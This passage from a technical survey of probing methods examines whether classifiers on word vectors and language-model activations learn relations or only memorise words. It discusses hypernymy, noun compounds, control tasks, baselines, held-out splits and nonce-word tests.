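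A classifier with a quadratic kernel can represent the comparison between $x$ and $y$, so Levy and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that polynomial kernels have the same flaw because they lack $x \cdot y$. Squaring the first formula produces the term $(x \cdot x_s)(y \cdot y_s)$, which gives the classifier access to every product of a coordinate of $x$ with a coordinate of $y$, and $x \cdot y$ is a sum of such products. If the classifier doesn't make the comparison, the reason must lie in the training pairs or the fitting.

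As a repair, Levy and colleagues built the comparison into a new kernel:

$$K_{\text{SIM}} = \left[(x \cdot y)(x_s \cdot y_s)\right]^{\alpha/2} \left[(x \cdot x_s)(y \cdot y_s)\right]^{(1-\alpha)/2}.$$

The first bracket contains the similarity within each pair, the second contains the similarity between pairs, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. With this kernel and a Gaussian one, which also includes $x \cdot y$, the slope fell from 0.935 to 0.618. At 80% recall, the classifier would accept about 49% of the mismatched pairs instead of 75%.

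F1 improved much less. Compared with the better of the two linear versions, the new kernel raised it from 0.665 to 0.687 on BLESS and from 0.229 to 0.244 on Levy, and lowered it on Kotlerman and Turney. Levy and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the kernel's nonlinearity. The only large gain, from 0.769 to 0.859, was on Baroni, the dataset whose false pairs were made by shuffling true ones. On the other datasets, a classifier gains little by checking whether the words belong together, so the improvement may be small because of the test sets as much as because of the kernel.

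Similarity is also a poor substitute for the relation, since "banana" resembles "apple" as well as "fruit". Levy and colleagues suspect that vectors of single words may lack the necessary information. When "animals such as cats" occurs in a text, the vector for "animal" records a following "such" and the vector for "cat" records a preceding one, but neither records that the two words occurred together.

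### Replies and reassessments

Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, disputed the claim about memorisation. They made lexical splits that discarded only about 30% of the pairs and used roughly 90% of the rest for training. Accuracy didn't fall dramatically, so they suggest that the large drops in the earlier study came from its small training sets. They also tested a dataset in which each word occurs only once in each slot, and the classifiers still performed well above chance. They propose that a classifier can learn a region of the vector space where typical category words lie. For example, "device" was in the BLESS training set, and "appliance", which has a similar vector, was in the test set.

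But they confirmed the more important finding. They added 139 mismatched pairs, such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon), to a BLESS test set, and the best classifier accepted 121 of them. Its average precision, which measures how consistently it ranks true pairs at the top, fell from 0.995 to 0.575. The set contained about 152 true pairs, so a classifier that couldn't tell true pairs from mismatched ones would score roughly 152/291, or 0.52. The average precision of an untrained measure that compares the two words' contexts rose slightly, from 0.818 to 0.882.

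Better lexical splits had therefore made the classifiers look more capable without helping them learn the relation. A classifier can still route an unfamiliar word to familiar items if the word lies near familiar words.

Washio and Kato attributed the classifiers' preference for the second word to how thesauruses, the source of most such datasets, are structured. A general word has many hyponyms, but a specific word has only one or a few hypernyms. In the HyperLEX dataset, one hypernym occurs in 62 pairs, while no hyponym occurs in more than four. They therefore limited how often any hypernym could occur in the training data. On lexical splits, this raised the concatenation classifier's F1 from 0.649 to 0.702 on HyperLEX and by about 0.03 on two other datasets. The classifiers also gave more weight to the first word. However, they still scored each pair by adding one number for each word,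 so they had become better at recognising typical members and categories but not at matching members to categories.

### Olive oil and baby oil

Research on noun compounds had the same problem. The task is to name the relation between a compound's two nouns, such as source in "olive oil" (oil from olives) or purpose in "baby oil" (oil for babies). Dima (2016), in *On the Compositionality and Semantic Interpretation of English Noun Compounds*, trained models to compute a compound's vector from those of its parts, then used them to classify the relation. These models did no better than a basic classifier without that training, probably because single words can be enough to predict the relation. If most compounds ending in "guide", such as "travel guide", have the label "topic", a classifier can label "fishing guide" correctly without using the word "fishing".

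Shwartz and Waterson (2018) measured this in *Olive Oil is Made of Olives, Baby Oil is Made for Babies* by splitting a dataset of 19,158 compounds and 37 relations in four ways. In each compound, the first noun is the modifier and the second is the head. The table gives F1 for Dima's best model, one that used only phrases connecting the two nouns in a large body of text (as "made of" connects "pipe" with "steel"), and one that used both these phrases and word vectors.

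| New in the test set | Training compounds | Dima's best model | Connecting phrases | Phrases and word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the combination | 14,369 | 0.725 | 0.538 | 0.714 |
| The modifier | 9,783 | 0.607 | 0.472 | 0.613 |
| The head | 9,185 | 0.450 | 0.448 | 0.510 |
| Both nouns | 4,730 | 0.334 | 0.423 | 0.421 |

Performance fell much more with new heads than with new modifiers, although the two training sets were nearly the same size, so Dima's model must have relied mainly on the head. The drop in the last row is harder to interpret because only a third of the training data was left. The phrase model's performance fell the least. Its input depends on both nouns together, information that separate word vectors leave out.

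A researcher who checked only the nearest neighbours of whole compounds could have wrongly ruled out routing when the classifier was in fact routing by the head noun. Shwartz and Waterson looked up the ten nearest neighbours of each test compound, using vectors for the compounds themselves, and only 28% of compounds had neighbours that mostly shared their label. For example, "majority party" was closest to "minority party", which has a different label. They attribute this more to inconsistent labelling than to the vectors.

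*Transfer and Multi-Task Learning for Noun-Noun Compound Interpretation* (2018) similarly concluded that lexical memorisation was the most likely explanation for high scores on two other sets of labels. Its classifiers got unseen compounds right only when the correct answer was one of the most frequent relations. *Paraphrase to Explicate* (2018) describes a lexical split as requiring a model to interpret a compound with two unfamiliar nouns from similar compounds seen in training. On that description, the split encourages routing by similarity instead of preventing it.

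### The same question for language-model activations

If both words are in the same sentence, a language model can compare them before the probe receives its input. The algebra above then no longer shows whether the probe, even a linear one, uses the relation between the words or only the individual words.

Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, examined the question in BERT, an early language model, though they placed the two words in separate sentences. They gave their probe both word vectors, along with their difference and coordinate-by-coordinate product, which supplied the missing comparison between the words. They also chose false pairs whose second word was another category of the same broad kind, such as "vehicle" for "skyscraper". A probe given only the category word scored close to the 50% expected by chance,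 so recognising typical category words did not help it identify true pairs.

The full probe reached 92.8% accuracy on new hyponyms when the categories were familiar from training, but only 58.5% when the categories were new as well. It had probably learned where the members of each category lie, so it could classify a new kind of building correctly because that word lay near the familiar buildings. Most of its errors (79.4%) were false positives. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that BERT has no systematic representation of hypernymy that the probe could find. But the data cover only nine categories, and with a third of the data held out at a time, the probe would have had about six to learn a general relation from.

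Two 2026 studies used lexical splits on newer models and got very different scores. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, put both words into one sentence, such as "The word animal relates to dog", and trained linear probes on the average activation. They then reversed the word order, which turns hypernymy into hyponymy. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at the best layer fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernymy and from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponymy, while accuracy on unrelated pairs stayed at 0.91.

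The drop for hyponymy suggests that the probe's answer depended partly on something other than the direction of the relation. The smaller drop for hypernymy is weak evidence that the probe detected the relation, because a probe that had only learned which slot holds the typical category word would also change its answer correctly when the words were swapped. Mismatched pairs such as "banana" and "animal" would distinguish between the two explanations, but Diera and Scherp's unrelated pairs are random words, which will rarely combine a typical member with a typical category.

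Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, took the vectors for the two words, $x$ and $y$, from different sentences, so the model could not compare the words. They used a bilinear probe, which gives each relation $r$ the score $x^\top W_r\, y$. If $W_r$ is the identity matrix, this is $x \cdot y$, and other matrices allow more flexible comparisons. After subtracting the score of the same probe trained on random vectors, they got a hypernymy F1 of 0.25 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.23 and 0.19 on two other language models, and 0.12 on fixed word vectors. When the probe had to be right in both orders for a pair to count, no relation scored above 0.18 on any model.

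Adding the missing term was therefore not enough, as Levy and colleagues had already found with their kernel. The probe's size may be partly responsible. For Llama, each matrix $W_r$ has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or nearly 17 million weights, but the dataset has only about 6,100 distinct word pairs for hypernymy. Cao and colleagues also took their main results from the final layer, whereas Diera and Scherp found the strongest signal in the middle layers. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, since one is accuracy on balanced classes and the other is F1, after a subtraction, on very unequal classes.

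*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports some evidence against the single-word explanation. The success of its linear probes varied widely across relations, and their decisions correlated with lexical cues. But when the researchers traced those decisions to individual tokens, the cues did not appear to be the main cause. Neither Diera and Scherp nor Cao and colleagues built a test set of mismatched pairs, so their lexical splits do not rule out the single-word learning that Levy and colleagues' fourth test exposed.

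## Baselines and harder test sets for probes

Levy and colleagues showed the weakness of the word-pair classifiers by comparing them with a classifier that received only the second word. Similarly, researchers who probe language models remove something from the experiment, such as the true labels or the model's training, and measure how far the score falls. Each comparison can rule out one explanation of a high score while leaving others open.

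| Comparison | Explanation it can exclude | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control task: same activations, a random label for each word | The probe memorised a label for each word | New items lie near familiar items with the same label |
| Untrained network: same labels, random weights | The architecture and the identity of the words are enough | Training made items with the same label similar for some other reason |
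| Surface features: spelling, length or word counts instead of activations | Those features are enough | Some other correlate of the property is enough |
| Nearest neighbour: the label of the most similar training item | Copying the closest item, by that measure of similarity | Routing by another measure |

### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. If "cat" was assigned the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to identify the word and recall its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

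The experiments used ELMo, a 2018 language model, and newspaper text with 45 possible tags. Some probes were linear, and others had a hidden layer, which lets a probe combine features nonlinearly.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

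The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one. A second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In its random version, a probe had to attach every occurrence of a given word by the same arbitrary rule, either to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the random version.

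In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, where the annotators had chosen the singular. The linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe itself combined a sign that the word was plural with a sign that it was a proper noun. If so, the error does not show whether ELMo combines the two.

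Selectivity is less useful once the test words are new. Let $q$ be the share of test tokens whose word also occurs in training, and $c$ the accuracy of guessing. The best possible accuracy on the control task is then

$$q + (1 - q)\,c.$$

Under a lexical split, $q$ is zero, so every probe scores about $c$ on the control task, no matter how much it can memorise. Selectivity is then accuracy on the real task minus a constant.

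Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but a classifier that only copies the label of its nearest neighbour can also be highly selective. In an invented example with 100 test tokens, the closest training vector belongs to the same word for 60 tokens, to a different word with the same tag for 35, and to a different word with another tag for 5. If repeated words keep their tags, copying the neighbour gives 95% accuracy on the real task. On the control task, it gets the 60 repeated words right and perhaps a tenth of the others by luck, for a total of 64%. Its selectivity is therefore 31 points, higher than that of any probe in the table. Random labels penalise a classifier for relying on the same word, but they also remove the shared labels between different words that made copying work.

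Low selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. The random tags depend on the word's identity, which the activations encode, so the activations can contribute to that success too.

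One alternative is to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, apply this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks with one of the unselective probes, and argue that the measure needs no tuning of the probe. In one version, the researcher trains the probe on a growing share of the data and adds up its losses on the next examples, so a probe that needs many examples gets a long code. This penalises memorisation but not routing, because a representation that puts similar items with the same label close together also gives a short code.

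A control task is most useful when its random labels follow the cue that a sceptic suspects the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning to predict whether patching a state (copying it into another run) will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen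 2.5 7B, so position can't be the whole explanation. Similarly, in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) assign random labels to pairs or triples of words when the property they probe belongs to a pair or triple.

### Networks without training

The second comparison keeps the labels but replaces the trained network with one whose weights are random. Hewitt and Liang used a version of ELMo with random layers on top of its trained word vectors. A linear probe on these layers tagged 96.3% of words with the correct part of speech, compared with 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the random layers and 31.4 for the second layer, so probes on the second layer apparently relied less on recognising individual words. Accuracy alone might have suggested that the second layer had learned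 nothing about parts of speech.

The accuracies are similar partly because most test words also occur in training. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 common probing datasets. In one part-of-speech dataset, the English Web Treebank, 89.7% of the test items also occur in the training data with only one label, so a lookup table would get them right. They removed those items and compared linear probes on BERT with those on a copy of BERT with random weights.

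On the full test set, the probes scored about 94% on BERT and 63% on the random copy (calculated from the reported drops). On the tenth that remained after filtering, they scored 79.7% and 25.9%. Filtering widened the gap from roughly 31 points to 54, without the need for a control task or description length. The gap was small or absent on some other tasks. Probes predicting whether two words were grammatically linked scored 66.5% on BERT and 62.7% on the random copy for the filtered items. Probes resolving ambiguous pronouns scored about 50% on both.

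The untrained networks in these two studies differ greatly. On the same newspaper treebank, a linear probe gets about 66% from the random copy of BERT and 96.3% from Hewitt and Liang's random layers. The architectures and training settings differ, but so do the inputs. Hewitt and Liang's layers receive ELMo's trained word vectors, which place similar words near each other. The copy of BERT has random word vectors, which don't, so a probe on it has almost no basis for treating an unfamiliar noun like the familiar ones. Beating this baseline shows that pretraining matters, but a probe could do so easily by treating new words like similar familiar ones, because pretraining makes their vectors similar.

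### The nearest-neighbour baseline

Running a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same training and test items gives a researcher more than a second total to compare. Suppose the baseline gets a share $B$ of the test items right and the probe a share $A$. The conflict items, by this measure of similarity, are exactly the ones the baseline gets wrong, a share $1 - B$. Even if all of the probe's errors fall on conflict items, its accuracy on them is at least

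$$1 - \frac{1 - A}{1 - B} = \frac{A - B}{1 - B}.$$

If the baseline gets 60% and the probe 90%, the probe must be right on at least 75% of the conflict items. If the figures are 93% and 95%, that minimum drops to 29%, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no task. The probe may do much better than that, but the researcher has to score the conflict items separately to find out.

Choosing a similarity measure remains a problem, because two sentences can share most of their words but have distant activations, or share no words but have close ones. It is safest to run the baseline on both the text and the activations. Even then, a linear probe can beat the single nearest neighbour while using the same similarities, as in the toy case with coloured shapes, so it is useful to add a baseline that compares each test item with the average of each class.

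### Training on easy items and testing on hard ones

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, split the data by difficulty, whereas the comparisons so far leave the test set unchanged or remove items from it. They trained a probe on the easy examples and tested it on the hard ones. To account for the difficulty of the test itself, they also trained a comparison probe on all the examples and gave it the same hard test. They treat better extrapolation from easy to hard examples as stronger evidence that the probe uses abstract linguistic knowledge encoded in the representations.

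In one task, a probe had to name the grammatical link between two words in a sentence, such as subject or object, from their BERT activations. Word pairs were treated as harder the farther apart they were. When the probe was trained only on adjacent words and tested on pairs more than four positions apart, its accuracy did not exceed 46% in any layer. Adding pairs two positions apart to the training set raised the maximum to 62%. The comparison probe reached up to 85%.

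Splitting by sentence length had much less effect. For part-of-speech tagging, a probe trained on short sentences usually scored one or two points below the comparison probe on long sentences, and never more than three.

Neither result fits the premise well. A word usually has the same kind of neighbours in a 35-word sentence as in a 12-word one. Its activation vector probably lies close to many training vectors with the same tag, so a probe that relies on resemblance should extrapolate easily to long sentences. Kunz and Kuhlmann themselves found sentence length a poor measure of difficulty for tasks about single words. Both explanations predict the small drop, so the likelihood ratio hardly favours either.

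The failure on distant words is ambiguous for a different reason. Distance changes which labels occur. In "cats and dogs", the treebank links the two nouns to each other, and "and" always stands between them. A probe trained only on adjacent words will see few examples of this link, if any, and it can't predict a label that was missing from its training data, whatever BERT encodes. Pairs two positions apart supply the missing examples, which may partly explain why the maximum rose to 62%. Randomly halving the training data lowered accuracy by at most one point, so which examples the probe trains on matters more than how many there are.

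Another split, in which the hard examples were those that probes learned slowly, supports this reading. The comparison probe did about as well on these examples as on ordinary ones, so they weren't really hard. Yet a probe trained only on quickly learned examples failed badly on them. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that such a training set leaves out whole patterns.

Their most informative split concerns words with more than one tag. Every training token had its word's most frequent tag, and every test token had a different one. For example, "record" might be a noun in the training sentences and a verb in the test. A probe that recalls the word's usual tag is certain to be wrong, so these are conflict items with respect to word identity. Depending on the layer, accuracy was 23 to 42 points lower than on an ordinary split, while the comparison probe's accuracy was 11 to 35 points lower. Probes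 on BERT's first layers did very badly, and probes on later layers did considerably better. Later layers must therefore supply something beyond the word's identity about how it is used in its sentence, though that could still be resemblance to other words used as verbs.

Extrapolation is evidence of abstract knowledge only when a probe without that knowledge would fail, and when the training items still teach what the test requires. Kunz and Kuhlmann accept part of this, cautioning that a failed extrapolation doesn't show that the knowledge is absent from the representation, since the probe may have relied on other features. They argue that false positives are currently the greater danger in probing, and the lookup-table result above is a good reason to agree.

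### New books and new topics

Even a cleverly chosen split of one dataset can be too lenient a test. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared several kinds of split with entirely new samples of text. In one probing task, a linear classifier on BERT had to detect whether two adjacent words in a sentence had been swapped. Its score is the share of a random guesser's errors that it avoids.

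| Test items for the swapped-words task | Share of errors avoided |
|---|---|
| Random split | 0.81 |
| Longest sentences | 0.70 |
| A cluster of neighbouring items | 0.71 |
| New sample from other books | 0.45 |

If half of the sentences contain a swap, 0.81 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90% and 0.45 to about 73%. The third row is the closest to a test for routing. The researchers picked a random item, put it and its nearest neighbours into the test set, and trained on everything else, so most test items had their closest neighbours removed from the training set. The probe still did far better on this test set than on the new books.

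These results don't show that removing neighbours is a weak test. The new sample came from Project Gutenberg, which consists largely of old books, and unfamiliar word order in older prose could look like a swap. The order of difficulty also varied between tasks. For a task about which word a sentence contains, the cluster (0.25) and the longest sentences (0.23) were slightly harder than the new books (0.28). How far a test set is from the training set depends on the property being probed as well as on the text.

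Cross-topic probing shows the same dependence more clearly. In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) used about 25,000 arguments on eight topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy. They trained some probes on all the topics and others on only some topics, then tested the second group on the remaining topics. The scores are F1, averaged over the classes and then over eight sets of representations, including BERT's and GPT-2's.

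| Task | Average change in F1 on new topics |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | −0.5 |
| Grammatical links | −1.2 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | −4.5 |
| Stance of the argument (for, against or neutral) | −11.0 |

The part-of-speech probe in the first row generalises well to new topics, but new words were a much harder test. When Waldis and colleagues looked only at test words that the probe hadn't met in training, tagging F1 was 14 points lower than on the full test set when the topics were new, and nearly 16 points lower when the topics were the same as in training. Changing the topic makes less difference to tagging because most words in an argument about nuclear energy also occur in arguments about gun control. But the words that mark an argument as "against" differ from topic to topic, so a stance probe loses many of its cues when the topic changes.

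A small drop can also mean that the score was low to begin with. Static word vectors, which ignore context, scored 26.5 on part of speech for familiar topics and 26.2 for new ones. Larger models didn't close the gap between familiar and new topics. Averaged over the four tasks, Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters scored 60.2 on familiar topics and 53.0 on new ones. ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, scored 56.9 and 52.3, so the larger model's advantage shrank from 3.3 points to 0.7 on new topics.

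### Places missing from the map

Sometimes a researcher can identify the shortcut in advance and hold out data to block it. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama-2's activations for place names to predict latitude and longitude. They raised the objection that the activations might encode only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn one pair of coordinates for each country from its training labels and put every Brazilian city somewhere in the middle of Brazil. In that case, the map would be in the probe's weights rather than in the model.

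They therefore held out whole regions, training the probe on the remaining places and testing it on the missing region. A probe that had learned one pair of coordinates per country would have none for a held-out country such as Brazil. For each place tested, they measured the fraction of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect predictions give 0. Across three sizes of Llama-2, the error for held-out regions was 0.16 to 0.17 worldwide, about 0.19 in the United States, and 0.43 to 0.47 in New York City.

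The first two figures rule out a bare list of countries, but not a list in which neighbouring countries have similar vectors. If the vector for Brazil resembles those for Argentina and Peru because the same texts mention all three, a probe never trained on Brazil will still place Brazilian cities in South America. This routing would be enough for a fairly low error when most other places are on other continents. A harder test would be whether the probe orders the cities within the held-out country correctly from north to south.

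*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured another shortcut, the spelling of place names, by predicting the coordinates from counts of short letter sequences, without a language model. Spelling accounted for half to two thirds of the variance that the probes explain for places in the world and the United States. But the probes also explained 63–77% of the variance that spelling left unexplained, so the activations carry a good deal of information about location beyond the letters of the name. For example, if spelling reached an $R^2$ of 0.5 and the probe 0.85, spelling would account for 59% of the probe's score, and the probe would explain 0.35 of the remaining 0.5, or 70%. For New York City, the scores couldn't separate a map of the city from cues in the names, which is consistent with the near-chance result on held-out boroughs.

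The spelling baseline shows how well spelling alone can do on ordinary test items, and the held-out regions stop one form of memorisation from helping. Neither accounts for similarity between neighbouring regions. Probes for harmful requests need a similar text baseline.

### Essays from another corpus

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, asked whether embedding models (language models that turn a whole text into one vector) represent how well a learner writes. They used 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine corpora, graded on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They measured agreement with the graders using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which counts a miss by two levels four times as heavily as a miss by one.

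Agreement averaged 0.587 over all models, layers and probe types when the training and test essays came from the same mixture of corpora. It fell to 0.379 when the researchers left one corpus out of training and tested on it. They also trained a baseline on only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

| | Same mixture of corpora | Held-out corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average agreement | 0.587 | 0.379 |
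| Three surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Lead of the probes | 0.141 | 0.043 |

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned patterns specific to particular corpora, such as topic, language and type of task. Each corpus has its own exam questions and its own mix of levels, so a probe can predict the level fairly well by recognising the corpus or the question.

The fall from 0.587 to 0.379 overstates the case by itself. The grades don't mean quite the same thing across corpora. In one corpus they are the level of the course the student attended, and in another they come from crowdsourced comparisons between essays. Testing on a left-out corpus therefore changes the labelling as well as the inputs, so even a perfect representation of proficiency would lose some agreement. In the Italian corpus, 775 of the 806 essays are at one of two adjacent levels, so there is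 little variation to predict. For five of the nine corpora, leaving out the corpus also removes its language from the training data.

The same difficulties affected the surface features, which lost 0.110, about half as much as the probes. The probes' shrinking lead over the surface features is therefore better evidence than the drop in the probes' own scores. On a new corpus, probes using thousands of activation values did only slightly better on average than three counts. Some individual probes did better, with agreement up to 0.520, but the best probe type and layer changed between settings, so a researcher couldn't have picked them in advance.

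### Grammaticality probes that transfer

Two studies from 2026 report much better transfer for a different property, whether a sentence is grammatical. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from news and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few words. They trained linear probes to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then tested the probes on collections of sentences that linguists had designed or judged.

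The test errors differ from the training errors. For example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table" has no stray or missing words, but its verb agrees with the wrong noun. The probes still separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the model's sentence probabilities did. Probability did better on pairs where both sentences are grammatical but one describes an implausible event. The probes also worked in languages they hadn't been trained on. With Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on English reached an AUROC of 0.83 on Swedish and 0.67 on Chinese, compared with 0.66 and 0.58 for probability. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well.

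*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) tested how well probes transfer between types of grammatical error in 25 models. It used 40 datasets of sentence pairs, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", with one grammatical phenomenon per dataset. For each model, Li and Kim trained one probe per dataset and tested each probe on all 40 datasets, which gives 1,600 combinations. A combination counted as a success if the probe was significantly more accurate, by at least five points, than probes trained on shuffled labels.

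In Llama-3.1-8B, 94% of the combinations succeeded, compared with 8% in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters. Success was nearly as common when Li and Kim counted only combinations of different phenomena. But the criterion for success was easy to meet. In the five strongest models, accuracy on English averaged about 67%, where guessing gives 50%. Probes were about seven points more accurate within a phenomenon than across phenomena when measured at the end of the sentence, and 14 points more accurate when measured at the word where the error appears. The signal therefore generalises across phenomena but is fairly weak, and part of it is specific to each phenomenon.

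### Average similarity and individual sentences

Li and Kim tested whether the probes transferred best between similar datasets. For each combination of datasets, they measured how alike the sentence lengths were, how many words the datasets shared, and how close their activations were on average. All three measures were related to accuracy. After they used a regression to remove the contribution of these measures, the remaining accuracy was still well above that of shuffled labels.

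This shows that differences in average similarity don't explain all the differences in accuracy, but we can learn little from it about why the probe gets a particular sentence right. Suppose three test datasets have average similarities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to the training data, and accuracies of 62%, 66% and 70%. Adjusting all three to the middle similarity gives 66% each. Extending the trend to zero similarity gives 58%, though no dataset had an average similarity that low. Both figures are above 50%, but they would be the same even if every correct answer had come from a nearby training sentence.

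Two datasets can also have low average similarity even when half of the test sentences have a close match in the training data. More importantly, Li and Kim computed similarity between the grammatical sentences of the two datasets, but routing depends on whether a test sentence is closer to the grammatical or to the ungrammatical training sentences. If a test sentence moves closer to both by the same amount, its average similarity rises and the probe's prediction stays the same.

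Their type of probe subtracts the average activation of the ungrammatical training sentences from that of the grammatical ones and uses the result as its direction. It therefore classifies a test sentence as grammatical when the sentence's activation is, on average, more similar to those of the grammatical training sentences than to those of the ungrammatical ones. Every linear probe relies on similarity in activation space, so a regression that removed all of this similarity would remove the probe's success too. It is more useful to ask which properties of the sentences make their activations similar.

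The sentence pairs are better evidence on part of that question than the regression is. "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump" have almost the same words, length and topic. A classifier that looks for training sentences with similar wording will find nearly the same ones for both, so it will usually give both the same label. One of those labels is wrong, so the classifier scores about 50%. Most pairs therefore already contain one conflict item with respect to wording. Accuracy above 50% on such pairs can't come from shared words or similar length alone.

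A second experiment tests whether probes rely on sentence probability by changing the training items. Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones, so Li and Kim trained probes on the least probable grammatical sentences and the most probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would learn to associate grammaticality with low probability and would do badly on ordinary test pairs. The largest loss in any of the 25 models was 3.2 points. Like adding items in the toy case, changing the training set breaks the link between the property and its rival, which adjusting the results afterwards can't do.

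Implausible sentences lowered accuracy less, by about one point compared with the plausible versions. In these datasets, every sentence, grammatical or not, combines verbs with nouns that make no sense together. Li and Kim also removed from the probe's direction any overlap with directions for plausibility, truth and similar properties. This had almost no effect except in small models.

These experiments rule out wording, probability and plausibility as complete explanations for the probe's accuracy, at least for the larger models. The probe could still be relying on some other similarity between training and test activations, such as a general signal that the last few words were hard to process. One could test for this by finding the training sentences whose activations are closest to those of each test sentence, then scoring the probe separately on test sentences whose neighbours have a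 different label from their own.

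## Nonsense words and matched contrasts as test items

Researchers can write test items whose nearest neighbours have the wrong label, as well as search for them in existing text. One method keeps the property being tested but removes the resemblance to other items, for example by replacing a sentence's words with invented (nonce) words while preserving its grammar. Another changes the property while keeping the items similar, as in mismatched word pairs like (banana, animal) or harmful requests rewritten as harmless ones. Nonce words may remove information that any reader would need, and matched items may still contain some other cue to the label.

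### Parsing the Jabberwocky

Readers of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" can tell that "slithy" describes "toves" without knowing what either word means. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) used this idea in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* to test probes that are meant to detect grammatical structure. Other researchers had often cited high scores from such probes as evidence that BERT encodes syntax. But the probes' test sentences were ordinary, so the meanings of the words also gave clues to the structure. A probe that links nouns to the verbs they usually go with can connect "dog" to "barked" without using grammar.

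Maudslay and Cotterell added regular endings to one-syllable pseudowords that look like English, which gave them 1,361 word types. They then took the test sentences of the English Web Treebank, a collection annotated with grammatical structure, and replaced each word with a random pseudoword of the same part of speech and form, such as a plural noun, wherever they had one. They kept the annotations unchanged and trained the probes only on ordinary sentences.

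Each annotation is a tree that links words to the words they depend on. In "The dog chased the cat", both nouns link to the verb, so "dog" and "cat" are two links apart. The structural probe, one of the two that Maudslay and Cotterell tested, learns a matrix $B$ such that

$$\| B(h_i - h_j) \|^2$$

approximates the number of links between words $i$ and $j$. They scored it by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. The perceptron probe also predicts distances, but its training rewards only the correct tree. Its score is the percentage of links it recovers.

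Both probes scored lower on the nonce sentences for all three models tested, the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT). The perceptron probe lost an average of 15.4 percentage points, but on BERT it still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that combined word positions with word vectors that don't depend on context.

One baseline for the structural probe ignores the words and predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length. When the words changed, BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017 (77%). The baseline's score can't change with the words, so BERT's correlation fell by 0.041. The 53% is large partly because BERT's lead was small to begin with. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next one.

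Maudslay and Cotterell caution that the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes rather than a lack of syntax in the models. They add that a fair test of the models would also train the probes on nonce sentences, but they had too few pseudowords to do this. As in the toy case with coloured shapes, training on ordinary sentences can lead a probe to put weight on meaning as well as grammar, even if the activations encode grammar perfectly.

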